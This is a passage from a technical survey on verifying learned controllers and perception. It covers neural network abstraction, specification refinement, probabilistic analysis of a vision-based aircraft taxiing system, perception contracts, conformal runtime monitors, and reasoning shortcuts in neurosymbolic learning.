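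Samples have a limited use in this method as well. A quick calculation on sampled steps gives a lower limit on each cell's error, so it can show that a grid is too coarse but not that it is fine enough. To show that a grid is fine enough, the solver needs the transition formula, and it slows down quickly as the number of variables grows. Variable cells also don't always give the smallest abstraction. On one linear system, an earlier method that also allows the error to vary needed 60 states where the new method needed 152, and 491 where the new method needed 1,431, although the earlier method took longer in the larger case.

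If the controller is a large network, an engineer can also abstract the network itself. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2020) proposes one way, which merges neurons so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. For example, a controller might compute a speed from two inputs, a and b, that lie between 0 and 1. One neuron computes 2a − b and another computes a + b. Each replaces negative results with 0, and the speed is their sum, so both outgoing weights are 1. The merged neuron uses the larger weight for each input, which gives 2a + b, and its outgoing weight is the sum of the original two, which gives a speed of 2 × (2a + b). This speed is at most 6, so the original network's speed is too.

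The merged network is too coarse to prove a limit of 4. It returns 6 when both inputs are 1, but the original returns 3, so the counterexample is spurious and the program splits the merged neuron again. Checking a counterexample this way is conclusive because it only requires running the original network on one input. Real networks also contain neurons that lower the output, and the method separates these from the ones that raise it before merging. *DeepAbstract*, by Ashok and colleagues, appeared the same year and merges neurons that respond similarly to sample inputs.

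Merging neurons has remained a supplement to other techniques. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition for such tools every year from 2021 to 2024, bounds each neuron's output and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. Merging also simplifies only the network. The battery controller's network is already small, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and the hard part of that problem is the battery's chemistry.

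### Making a specification easier to learn

So far the specification has stayed fixed while the model or the controller changed. A specification can also be correct but too coarse to learn from. If a robot must reach a target area that includes a walled-off room, training may lead it towards the part it cannot reach. AutoSpec, which Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, describe, changes the specification itself to give better guidance. (A different system with the same name writes rules for agents that call software tools.)

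AutoSpec works on specifications made up of "reach" and "avoid" tasks, which can be sequential or alternatives to each other. It represents each specification as a graph whose nodes are regions and whose edges are tasks, such as "get from the start to the middle region without touching a wall". If the policy for an edge succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec records runs and tries four procedures in order.

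- **SeqRefine** shrinks the target to the part that runs have reached, and adds the places where failed runs ended to the area to avoid.
- **AddRefine** inserts a waypoint around the midpoints of successful runs, so that the policy can learn two short tasks instead of a long one.
- **PastRefine** finds a boundary between the starting points of successful and failed runs, and keeps only the successful side.
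- **OrRefine** adds a detour through another region from which the specification already allows a move to the target.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the new specification also satisfies the old one. For instance, a robot that reaches the smaller target has also reached the larger one, and a robot that goes through a waypoint first has still reached the target. They tested each procedure in a simulated nine-room building designed to contain the problem that the procedure addresses.

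| Procedure | Problem | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine, target | Part of the target is blocked | 15% | 85% |
| SeqRefine, area to avoid | The shortest route uses a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | The route is too long for one policy | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | Some starting points cannot lead to the goal | 40% | 80% |

OrRefine made it possible to complete a task whose direct route never succeeded. In a building with 100 rooms, the procedures together raised the success rate from almost zero to about 60%. With randomly placed walls and regions, the rate rose from about 20% to 60% according to the main text, or about 50% according to the appendix. The average running time rose from 240 to 390 seconds.

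These are large gains, but none of the results comes close to the experiments' 99% threshold. The published algorithm keeps a refinement only if it passes the threshold, so the experiments apparently used a looser rule. The proof does not establish how often a policy succeeds, and even a specification that no run can satisfy would pass it.

AutoSpec also needs successful runs to compute a refinement, so it can fail where help is most needed. With a different learning algorithm, which split its training across all the edges at once, the controller still could not reach three of the regions in the 100-room building, and AutoSpec had no successful runs to use. A refined region can also include a trap, because SeqRefine draws the smallest convex shape around the points that runs have reached, and those points may lie on both sides of the trap.

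### When a change weakens the requirement

Changing the specification alters the set of permitted traces, whereas refining the model does not. AutoSpec only removes traces from that set, so its changes strengthen the requirement. Other changes make a policy look more successful by permitting what the owner had forbidden. In Delgrange's warehouse, a blocked corridor makes part of the original specification impossible to satisfy, and a language model proposes a revised one. The revision may be sensible, but proving that the robot meets it does not prove that the robot meets the original.

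Whether a change strengthens or weakens a requirement depends on where it occurs in the specification:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Smaller target to reach | Stronger |
| Larger area to avoid | Stronger |
| Extra waypoint | Stronger |
| Later deadline | Weaker |
| New condition, such as "if the corridor is clear" | Weaker |
| Smaller area in which a speed limit applies | Weaker |

Removing starting points can make the requirement stronger or weaker. It becomes stronger if runs from the removed points count as failures, as they do in the proof for AutoSpec. It becomes weaker if those runs are no longer counted, and the success rate can then rise without any improvement in the policy. PastRefine is therefore reasonable for an intermediate region, where an earlier policy can learn to arrive at a good point, but not for the places where customers will switch the robot on.

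A program can test whether a new formula weakens the old one by searching for a trace that satisfies the new formula but not the old one. Suppose the old rule is "never in the forklift lane" and the new one is "never in the forklift lane unless the corridor is blocked". The search returns a trace in which the corridor is blocked and the robot is in the lane, and the owner can decide whether that is acceptable. If the search finds nothing, the new formula is at least as strong as the old one.

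This comparison is valid only if both formulas use the same labels. If somebody narrows the forklift lane on the map, "never in the forklift lane" permits more, even though its wording hasn't changed. An engineer who has changed both the specification and the policy should therefore also score the new policy against the old formula, using the old labels.

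## Proving safety when perception is sometimes wrong

The battery controller in the previous section acted on a measured voltage and temperature. A controller that acts on camera images can work exactly as designed and still break a rule if the network that interprets the images interprets one incorrectly. A proof about the closed loop therefore has to allow for these errors, but nobody can write an exact formula for how a stretch of tarmac will look on camera in sun, in rain or at dusk.

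*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and neural network in the model with a table that gives the probability of each possible reading in each true situation. The rest of the loop consists of a controller and a description of how the vehicle moves, both of which a model checker can handle.

### Replacing the camera and the network with a table

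The study concerns an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses a photograph to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its heading. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line, and it must never point more than 35 degrees away from it. Because the estimates are random, the model checker computes the probability that the aircraft ever breaks each rule.

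Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the taxiway into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide: far left, left, centred, right and far right. They divided the heading into left, straight and right, each covering about 23 degrees. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted its readings. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, the network classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. Engineers call a table of these counts a confusion matrix, and most already make one when they evaluate a classifier.

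The two tables contain 25 and 9 numbers, and would be no larger if the network had a billion parameters. The probabilistic model checker PRISM analyses 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

### A wrong turn, calculated by hand

The first two steps are short enough to work out on paper. Păsăreanu and colleagues do not give this calculation, but its numbers and rules all come from their tables and their controller. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight, and the following rows matter:

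| True class | Probability of each reading |
|---|---|
| Position: centred | centred 0.842, right 0.148, left 0.010 |
| Position: right | right 0.658, centred 0.339, far right 0.002, left 0.001 |
| Heading: straight | straight 0.675, left 0.304, right 0.021 |
| Heading: right | right 0.516, straight 0.377, left 0.107 |

The controller turns right if the readings are "centred" and "heading left". It also turns right if the position reading is "left" or "far left" and the heading reading is "left" or "straight". At the first step, the probability of a right turn is therefore

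0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) ≈ 0.266.

This turn is a mistake, and it puts the aircraft in the right-hand band, heading right. A second right turn would take it past the 35-degree limit. The probability of that turn is

0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) ≈ 0.037.

Multiplying the two gives about 0.0098, so roughly one aircraft in a hundred breaks the heading rule by this route on its second move.

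The mirror-image route adds almost nothing. The aircraft wrongly turns left at the first step with probability 0.121, but a second left turn then has a probability of only about 0.00004, because the network never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the network does better when the aircraft is heading left because of the camera's position.

Accuracy per image would have been a poor guide here, as it was for the braking car. The network gets the position band right in only 62% of images and the heading in 70%, and an aircraft that needs no correction gets one 39% of the time. But most mistakes are harmless because the controller usually corrects them after the next image. After the mistaken right turn, it steers back to the left with probability 0.76. With probability 0.20 it steers straight ahead and the aircraft enters the far right band,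 from which it can still recover.

### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which rejects images that the network is likely to misread. Using 5,554 other images, they looked for patterns in the network's internal values that occurred only when its estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces one of these patterns, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system enters a safe state.

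The guard accepted 82.1% of the 11,108 images. On these, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 65.8% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. The probability of the two-step route fell by more than half, to about 0.237 × 0.018, or 0.0043. Most of the improvement comes from the network misreading a right heading as left less often, in 4.8% of the accepted images compared with 10.7% of all images.

The model assumes, in the guard's favour, that the aircraft can take up to ten photographs without moving and that rejections are independent of one another. Ten rejections in a row would then occur about three times in a hundred million attempts (0.179^10). But if low sun caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine as well.

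### What the table assumes

The two-step calculation multiplies the probability of a position reading by that of a heading reading, which treats errors in the two as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues make this simplification to keep the model small. A joint table, with a row and a column for each of the 15 combinations of position and heading, would make it unnecessary. The calculation also multiplies probabilities across time, which treats errors in successive photographs as independent, and a joint table would not fix this.

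The images also have to be representative, and the mix of conditions must not change after the engineers have collected them. Even in a representative sample, some rows come from far fewer images than others. The "centred" row comes from 4,084 images, but the "far left" row, which matters most to the risk of leaving the taxiway, comes from 398.

The analysis also assumes that error rates are the same throughout a class. An aircraft heading 11 degrees to the left counts as "straight", but at 12 degrees it counts as "left". TaxiNet's heading estimates are off by nearly 8 degrees on average, so misreadings are much more likely near such a boundary than in the middle of a class. The table averages over all positions and headings in a class, but a real aircraft may stay near a boundary for several steps.

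Finally, the motion model gives each combination of class and action a single successor, the same simplification that hid the braking car's movement. The results are therefore estimates, not guaranteed bounds. The analysis also assumes that "centred" was the right concept to label. The next section covers that assumption and error bounds for monitors.

### A separate table for each condition

Lighting shows how much the assumption about time can matter. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* splits the Boeing images into bright and dark sets and makes a joint table for each. TaxiNet reads the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was centred and heading straight, the network got both right in 964 bright images and 499 dark ones, and read the heading as left in 44 bright images and 621 dark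 ones.

The study then computes the probability of breaking either rule during two stretches of 20 steps each. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9, and the calculation assumes the worst case for the remaining 0.1.

| Lighting in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
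| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

The single table gives a figure that is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the correct value for a dark one. It treats the lighting as if it were chosen at random for each photograph. In reality, a dark photograph usually follows another dark one, so errors come in runs. Multiplying a pooled error rate by itself therefore understates the chance of two misreadings in a row, just as multiplying the failure rates of the camera and the brakes understated the chance of both failing when each failed only in rain.

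Separate tables also help an engineer decide where a system may operate. The same study models a small racing car that senses the track by laser, with separate tables for left bends, right bends and straights. The worst-case probability of failure is 0.338 over four left bends but 0.069 over four right bends, so the car is much better suited to clockwise circuits.

When the order of the conditions is unpredictable, the study uses a rule that covers every order. The rule relies on a requirement on the aircraft's likely position that holds at the start of each stretch and, if there has been no violation, again at the end. If the probability of a violation during any one stretch is then at most ε, the probability over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For bright stretches alone, ε can be as low as 0.01, which limits the risk over five stretches to about 5%. For bright and dark stretches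 in any order, the study's proof uses ε = 0.306, which raises the five-stretch limit to 84%. This limit is valid but useful mainly as a reason not to taxi in the dark with this network.

Someone still has to collect images of each condition. The method also treats the conditions as distinct, so it has no table for light that fades gradually.

### Replacing single numbers with ranges

Even under fixed conditions, a table of observed frequencies contains sampling error. The row for a left heading contains a zero, but by the 3/n limit from the previous section, an error that never occurred in 2,101 images could still have a true rate of about 0.14%. Replacing the zero with that rate makes the left-hand route in the taxiing example about 20 times more likely, but at roughly one in 10,000 it is still much rarer than the right-hand route.

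Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence ranges for their results, but their tool could not get beyond four steps within two hours. They had to leave out every transition with a count of zero to get even that far. This made little difference in the one case where they could compare.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) put the ranges into the model itself. For each cell of the state space, they count the readings and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval around each frequency, a conservative confidence interval that remains valid for small samples. They also let a cell have several successors. Their program computes how far the system moves from each corner of the cell and allows every cell within that range. The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model whose transition probabilities are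 known only to lie within ranges.

The model checker finds the worst case by using the most harmful probabilities that the ranges allow and that add up to 1, and the most harmful successor wherever there are several. On the taxiing route, if each entry can take any value in its own 95% interval, the probability of two wrong right turns lies between about 0.008 and 0.013, rather than exactly 0.0098. This is again a hand calculation from the published counts. With thousands of images per row, sampling error changes this probability by less than a third, whereas the change from bright to dark multiplied the risk by 18.

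The resulting guarantee has two parts. With a stated confidence, the model built from the data contains the real system, and if it does, the real system satisfies the specification with at least the computed probability. The first part is weaker than it looks, because Peper and colleagues' algorithm divides the permitted 5% error among the possible readings in each cell but not among the cells. In a model with 576 cells, a 5% error rate per cell would allow about 29 cells to have a wrong range. The real number is probably smaller because the ranges are conservative, but the 95% confidence describes a single cell better than the whole model. The algorithm also computes ranges only for readings that occurred in the data.

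*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) corrects for this by dividing the permitted error among the table's entries and giving unobserved readings an upper limit above zero. For TaxiNet's 34 entries, each interval would need a confidence of about 99.85% for the whole table to reach 95%. The upper limit for the zero entry then rises from 0.14% to about 0.34%.

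### Checking the ranges in a new environment

A model built from data in one place may not fit another. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of change. A new controller may take the aircraft to the edge of the taxiway more often, but this doesn't affect a table that has a separate row for each position. A new airport or season can change the error rates within the rows. Giving each error rate as a range offers some protection against this second kind of change, but the width of the range depends on the number of images, not on how different the new airport is. Collecting more images at the first airport narrows the ranges, so the second airport's error rates become less likely to fall within them.

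Peper and colleagues therefore test the model against new data. For each cell, they count the readings in the new environment and add one to every count, so that no reading is treated as impossible. They then generate many sets of error rates that are plausible given these counts. The cell's conformance confidence is the fraction of these sets that lie entirely within the model's ranges. For the whole system, they report the median confidence over all cells.

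This was tested on a simulated agent that has 100 steps to travel from one corner of a 12-by-12 square to within 2 units of the point (10, 10) without hitting the barriers on the two far sides. The agent knows where it is but receives only a noisy estimate of where the goal is. The conformance confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four data sets from the original environment, and zero in ten environments that shifted the estimates by 2.45 units or more.

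The separation is perfect, but the test was easy. A shift of 2.45 units already cuts the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50%, and Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not be certain whether the model still applied. Engineers would most need the test for these smaller shifts. The median is also lenient, since it can be high even if the confidence is near zero in almost half of the cells. The paper's theorem on new environments covers its most conservative method, which takes the lowest value over all cells. Peper and colleagues avoid the lowest value in practice because a cell with little new data gets a low score whether or not anything has changed there.

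Wider ranges are more likely to contain the new environment's error rates, but they lower the proved probability of success, because the model checker computes it using the most harmful probabilities in those ranges.

### How cell size changes the proof

Peper and colleagues also varied the size of the cells for the same agent. The second column follows from the size of the square.

| Cell width | Number of cells | Proved probability of success | Conformance confidence |
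|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 144 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 225 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 256 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 576 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

The agent and its noise are the same in every row, so only the proof improves. As with the braking car, large cells add movements to the model that the agent can't make. An agent that moves 0.6 units to the right at each step can still be in the same 1.0-wide cell after one step, so the model includes an impossible run in which the agent stays there forever and never arrives. Cells 0.5 wide remove this run.

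But smaller cells need more data. Halving the width quadruples the number of cells in a two-dimensional space, and multiplies it by eight if the model also includes speed. At 200 estimates per cell, the number used in the paper's main experiment, the coarsest grid needs 28,800 estimates and the finest needs 115,200. If the engineer spread 28,800 estimates over the finest grid, each cell would get only 50, and the range around a frequency of one half would widen from about 7 percentage points on either side to about 14. The wider ranges would offset some of the precision gained from smaller cells. Each smaller cell also gets less validation data, which probably explains why conformance confidence tends to fall as the cells shrink.

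These figures show only a general trend. Conformance confidence was higher at 0.5 than at 0.75. The proved probability rose tenfold when the cell width fell only from 0.8 to 0.75, so the exact position of the cell boundaries may matter as much as cell width. Most importantly, the paper's main table also uses cells 0.5 wide, but its proved probability is only 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from the most favourable starting point. The paper doesn't explain why these results differ from 0.9998. It describes the noise in the training data once as constant and once as growing with distance, up to eightfold in variance, so the two experiments may have used different settings. An engineer should repeat such a test on the system in question rather than copy a cell width from the table.

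The agent succeeded in all the simulated runs in its original environment, so the proved 0.69 reflects a loose bound rather than an unreliable agent, though a loose bound can still make a proof useless. In a second experiment, a car has to gather momentum to climb a hill, and a network estimates the car's position from images. The paper reports results for only two starting points, 0.9991 for each, and both are just a few steps from the top, with the car already near full speed.

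### Sets of permitted readings

All the methods so far depend on how often errors occur. A perception contract instead lists the readings permitted in each true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Conformance means the network's reading is always on the list. Correctness means the controller keeps the system within a chosen set of safe states, whichever permitted reading it receives. If both conditions hold, the system stays safe no matter how often permitted errors occur or how they cluster.

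The taxiing aircraft shows the strength and weakness of this approach. When the aircraft is in the right-hand band and heading right, it breaks the rule only if it turns right again. Five of the 15 possible combinations of position and heading readings cause that turn, so a contract for this state can permit the other 10. If dusk made some of those 10 much more common, the error table would be out of date, but a proof based on the contract would be unaffected. However, TaxiNet breaks the contract, because it produces one of the five forbidden combinations in about 3.7% of images. The contract cannot be used to calculate the resulting risk, whereas the table gives a figure of 0.0098 for the two-step route.

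For outputs that vary continuously, a specification's author needs a compact way to write down the permitted sets. Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, propose one that people can read. They divide the states of a lane-keeping car into cells and, in each cell, fit a linear formula that predicts the perception network's typical estimate from the true value. An optimiser then finds the largest circle around that prediction within which every estimate is safe. Leaving heading aside, an entry might state that between 0.9 and 1.2 metres from the lane's centre, the estimate should be within 0.2 metres of nine tenths of the true distance. An auditor can see from this that the network underestimates large deviations, and can also see how much error the controller tolerates.

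These sets are safe by construction, and Hsieh and colleagues confirmed this by running a program checker on the controller's code. They could only measure how often the real network's estimates fall inside the sets. With the finest of three grids, the share of estimates inside the sets was above 90% in several cells, and it rose when they tested on one type of road instead of three. They warn against reading this share as the probability that the car is safe, because it depends on how they sampled the test images.

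In some cells the share was close to zero because of the specification, not the network. The specification required that the car's deviation never increase from one step to the next. If the car is perfectly centred, any error in the estimate increases the deviation, so the permitted circle shrinks to a point. Other ways of measuring deviation moved these cells elsewhere or reduced their number. A low share may therefore mean the requirement is too strict, and the author should rule this out before retraining the network.

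Contracts can also show when a system should not operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies an algorithm that refines contracts using both data and the safety requirement to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates. The analysis finds conditions under which each is safe, and it identifies a low sun as a condition that may be unsafe.

### Correcting the reading during operation

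A contract gives the permitted readings for a known state, but a controller on the road has to work from a reading. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse to infer all the states that could have produced the reading, and the controller acts as if the car were in the riskiest of them. If the camera's estimate could mean that the car in front is anywhere from 12 to 20 metres away, the controller brakes as if it were 12 metres away.

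They tested this in 54 simulated driving scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, 45 ended in a collision or a departure from the lane. The correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened the journeys by only 2.8% on average. In the other 12, the set of inferred states did not always contain the true one, so the method's safety theorem did not apply.

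Miao and colleagues learned the inferred sets from about 5,000 pairs of states and readings, and on test data the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If failures were independent, the sets for ten readings in a row would all contain the true state only about 40% of the time. Most isolated failures evidently do no harm, since the correction still rescued 33 scenarios, but the proof doesn't cover any run in which a failure occurs.

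The theorem also requires that states can be ordered by risk, so that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. This is plausible for braking behind another car but doubtful for steering. A left turn that keeps a car near the right edge in its lane could push a car near the left edge out of the lane, even if the second car was slightly further from its nearest edge.

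Scarbro and Mangal's method doesn't need such an order. It uses the error ranges to track the probability of each state, given all the actions and readings so far, and blocks any action that isn't likely enough to be safe. In their worked example, an action is safe only in the first of two states. The probability of that state is between 0.4 and 0.6 before the reading, and between 0.538 and 0.871 after it. If the threshold is 0.6, the system blocks the action, because its probability of being safe could be as low as 0.538.

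The error rates can take any value within their ranges at each step, so this method can also cover errors that cluster, as long as the ranges include the higher rates within those clusters. This flexibility requires more computing time. The version with a guarantee works on the smaller of the paper's test problems but is too slow for the largest. For those, Scarbro and Mangal offer a faster version that relies on sampling and has no such guarantee.

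## Detecting predicates that do not mean what they say

The error tables in the previous section compare a network's readings with the aircraft's known true position. Many labelling functions are deployed without such a comparison. A predicate such as "pedestrian ahead" may then be right apart from scattered mistakes, or it may consistently respond to something else, such as red lights. Statistics can bound scattered mistakes, but if the predicate responds to the wrong thing, more runs of the same kind only make it look more reliable.

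### How scattered mistakes add up

Suppose a warehouse robot must always stay outside the forklift lane, and it does. Once a second, a camera network labels whether the robot is outside the lane, and it is right 99% of the time, with independent errors. A monitor that checks the rule against these labels raises no alarm over 100 seconds only if all 100 are right. The probability of that is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the monitor raises a false alarm in about 63% of runs. To bring that down to 1%, the network would have to be right 99.99% of the time.

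With "eventually", the same errors make the checker miss violations. A single wrong "yes" satisfies "eventually at the charger", so a robot that never reaches the charger would pass in 63% of runs.

A common repair is to raise the alarm only after two wrong-looking labels in a row, which cuts false alarms to about 1% of runs. The monitor then misses any incursion that lasts a single second. The reduction in false alarms also depends on the labelling errors being independent. If glare causes the errors in ten-second bursts, the same 1% error rate produces a false alarm in about 10% of runs, and waiting for a second label hardly changes that.

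*Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues, 2020) attaches a required probability to each perceived predicate instead of to the whole formula. A specification can then require more certainty about avoiding a hostile patrol than about reaching a destination. But these requirements don't determine the probability that the whole mission succeeds. If errors are independent, a requirement of 99% at each step still allows a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 steps.

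### One error bound for many formulas

A monitor loses information when it reduces each measurement to yes or no. It can instead keep a score that grows with the margin and is positive when the predicate holds. For "more than one metre from the lane", the score is the distance in metres minus one. Tumova and colleagues give the usual rules for scoring a whole formula. "And" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" takes the larger, while "always" takes the smallest score over time and "eventually" takes the largest.

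Suppose the estimated scores â and b̂ are each within ε of the true scores a and b. Then

min(â, b̂) ≤ min(a + ε, b + ε) = min(a, b) + ε,

min(â, b̂) ≥ min(a − ε, b − ε) = min(a, b) − ε.

The same argument works for the maximum and can be repeated for each operator, so the estimated score of a formula of any length built from minima and maxima is within ε of its true score. If a robot's estimated scores at three steps are 1.4, 0.9 and 0.6, and ε is 0.5, the true score of "always" is at least 0.1, so the rule holds. If ε were 0.7, the monitor could not certify the run.

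*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, by Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, finds ε by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a limit on the next one. The researchers run the monitor on 1,000 episodes whose true states they know, scale the quantities to comparable units, and record the largest overestimate in each episode. They ignore underestimates because these can't lead the monitor to certify an unsafe run. For a 90% guarantee, ε is the 901st smallest of the recorded errors. If a new episode comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so it stays within ε with probability at least 901/1,001. Because this limit covers all the scores together, an operator can combine them into new formulas without retraining or recalibrating.

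Hoxha and colleagues tested two versions of the monitor on a simulated robot that crosses a junction with three pedestrians. Both receive small overhead images, with fog, noise or compression, and estimate seven quantities such as the clearance in front. One version estimates the current values and stores them. The other directly estimates the smallest and largest values over five windows of time. For the rule that the front has been clear throughout a window, the error bounds were:

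| Steps the rule looks back | Bound with stored values | Bound with direct estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 2.25 | 0.56 |

With stored values, error accumulates again as a larger ε, because a longer window contains more estimates and any of them may be far off. Direct estimates avoid most of this growth but are harder to learn. They gave the tighter bound at every window length on 567 driving scenes recorded by Waymo. The traffic in those scenes was real, but the researchers used bird's-eye pictures drawn from the recorded data instead of real camera images.

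Each bound in the table applies to one formula at one random moment in an episode. A bound for the whole family of formulas is at least as large. A bound that holds throughout an episode is much larger. For the four-step window with direct estimates, it rises from 0.39 to 5.82. With the larger bound, the monitor can certify only 49.8% of moments instead of 96.7%, although the rule held at practically all of them.

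A monitor can also meet a 90% guarantee while missing many rare violations. In the Waymo scenes, one safety-critical rule held 96% of the time. The monitor with direct estimates certified as safe 31.9% of the moments when the rule did not hold. These errors make up about 1.3% of all moments, well within the 10% that the guarantee allows. An author who worries about misses should ask for the error rate among violations, which this guarantee doesn't limit.

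Finally, the guarantee assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration episodes. Hoxha and colleagues drew their calibration and test scenes at random from one collection, which makes the assumption plausible there. A new city or a week of snow could violate it, and the monitor would still issue certificates even though the guarantee no longer held.

### Right verdicts from wrong meanings

Calibration compares each estimate with a true value, so it would reveal a predicate that measures the wrong thing. But engineers often have only verdicts on whole runs, not true values for the predicates. *Time to Reason* (2026) describes this situation for the rule "do not package until inspection has been completed". Each sequence of images is labelled only as a pass or a fail, and a network must learn from these labels what inspection and packaging look like.

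A network can get every verdict right while attaching the wrong meanings to its predicates. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut. In its main example, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network trained on correct decisions to stop or go can report "red light" for pedestrians and "pedestrian" for red lights, and still get every decision right. Data on every combination of pedestrians and lights would not help, because swapping the two labels never changes the decision.

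Confusing pedestrians with red lights does no harm while the rule stays the same. But if the same network is used in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians. A proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" would actually be about red lights. The vocabulary could express both rules if the predicates meant what their names suggest, so it isn't at fault.

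A network can also merge the meanings of different symbols. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) considers a network that learns to recognise digits using the sums of pairs as labels. Nine ordered pairs of digits add up to 10, and a network that classifies every such pair as 8 and 2 gets all these sums right.

### The renaming test

Whether training on verdicts can settle a predicate's meaning depends partly on the formula, so a specification's author can check this before training anything. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) use a test based on renamings, which replace each label with another or leave it alone, and may map two labels to the same one. If a renaming never changes the formula's verdict on any possible trace, no amount of training on verdicts can rule it out. If any such renaming replaces a predicate with a different one,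 that predicate cannot be grounded through the formula.

Take the rule "never enter a zone that is hot or wet", where each zone is hot, wet or plain. For comparison, take "reach a, then later b". Swapping the two named labels has different effects on the two rules:

| Rule | Trace | Verdict | Trace after the swap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hot or wet | plain, hot | violated | plain, wet | violated |
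| Never hot or wet | plain, wet | violated | plain, hot | violated |
| Never hot or wet | plain, plain | satisfied | plain, plain | satisfied |
| Reach a, then later b | a, b | satisfied | b, a | violated |

The first rule does not exclude the swap because the order of terms in an "or" doesn't matter. Three labels allow 27 renamings, and the rule leaves four possible: the intended one, the swap, and the two that call both kinds of dangerous zone by one name. "Plain" keeps its meaning in all four, since any other name for it would turn a permitted run into a violation.

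Under the second rule, the trace "a, b" is enough to rule out the swap. If the third label is "floor", only the intended reading remains. The trace "a, b" satisfies the rule only if a and b keep their names. If the floor were called "a", the rule would wrongly accept "floor, b", and if it were called "b", the rule would wrongly accept "a, floor".

The test assumes that training covers every possible trace. If no training run visits b without first visiting a, a network can label the floor "a" and still get every verdict right. The training data should therefore include the traces that rule out each unwanted renaming.

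Testing only for swapped labels can miss other shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, and these include rotations. For example, a rule might require a traffic light to change at every step, from green to yellow, yellow to red and red to green. A network that swaps two colours will get some verdicts wrong, but one that labels green as "yellow", yellow as "red" and red as "green" will get every verdict right.

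Umili and colleagues applied the test to tasks in a small grid world with five labels: pickaxe, gem, door, lava and empty cell. Five labels allow 3,125 renamings. For "visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order", 24 survive, because the three named places can exchange names in six ways, and the gem and the empty cell can each be called either "gem" or "empty cell". On average, about 27 renamings survived for tasks made of visits and sequences, and about 6 when the tasks also included things to avoid. These counts include the intended reading. Their program discards a renaming as soon as a short trace rules it out. It took less than a second on average, compared with about seven minutes for trying every renaming in full.

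Umili and colleagues consider these numbers low, while Marconato and colleagues call the number of shortcuts in such tasks extremely high. For someone writing a safety rule, the total matters less than whether any remaining renaming changes a predicate that this rule or a later one relies on.

### Remedies and what they achieved

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested several remedies on networks that learn digits from sums. Without a remedy, DeepProbLog, a system that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, identified only 8% of the digits correctly, no better than guessing. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 means the network finds every instance of each digit and makes no false reports. Semantic loss is a training method that penalises a network for predictions that break the rule.

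| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Labels for every image of a 4 or a 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| The same labels, plus a penalty for using only a few of the ten digits | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| One labelled image per digit, with classification by similarity | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Labels for two digits did little to help the network identify the other eight. One labelled image of each digit worked much better, but only with a network that classifies by similarity to those images. DeepProbLog's ordinary network scored only 0.55, even after initial training on the same images and more than 150 altered copies. Every predicate also needs its own example. On a task with shapes and colours, DeepProbLog with similarity scored 0.94 when every concept had a labelled image, 0.65 when one had none, and 0.42 when two had none.

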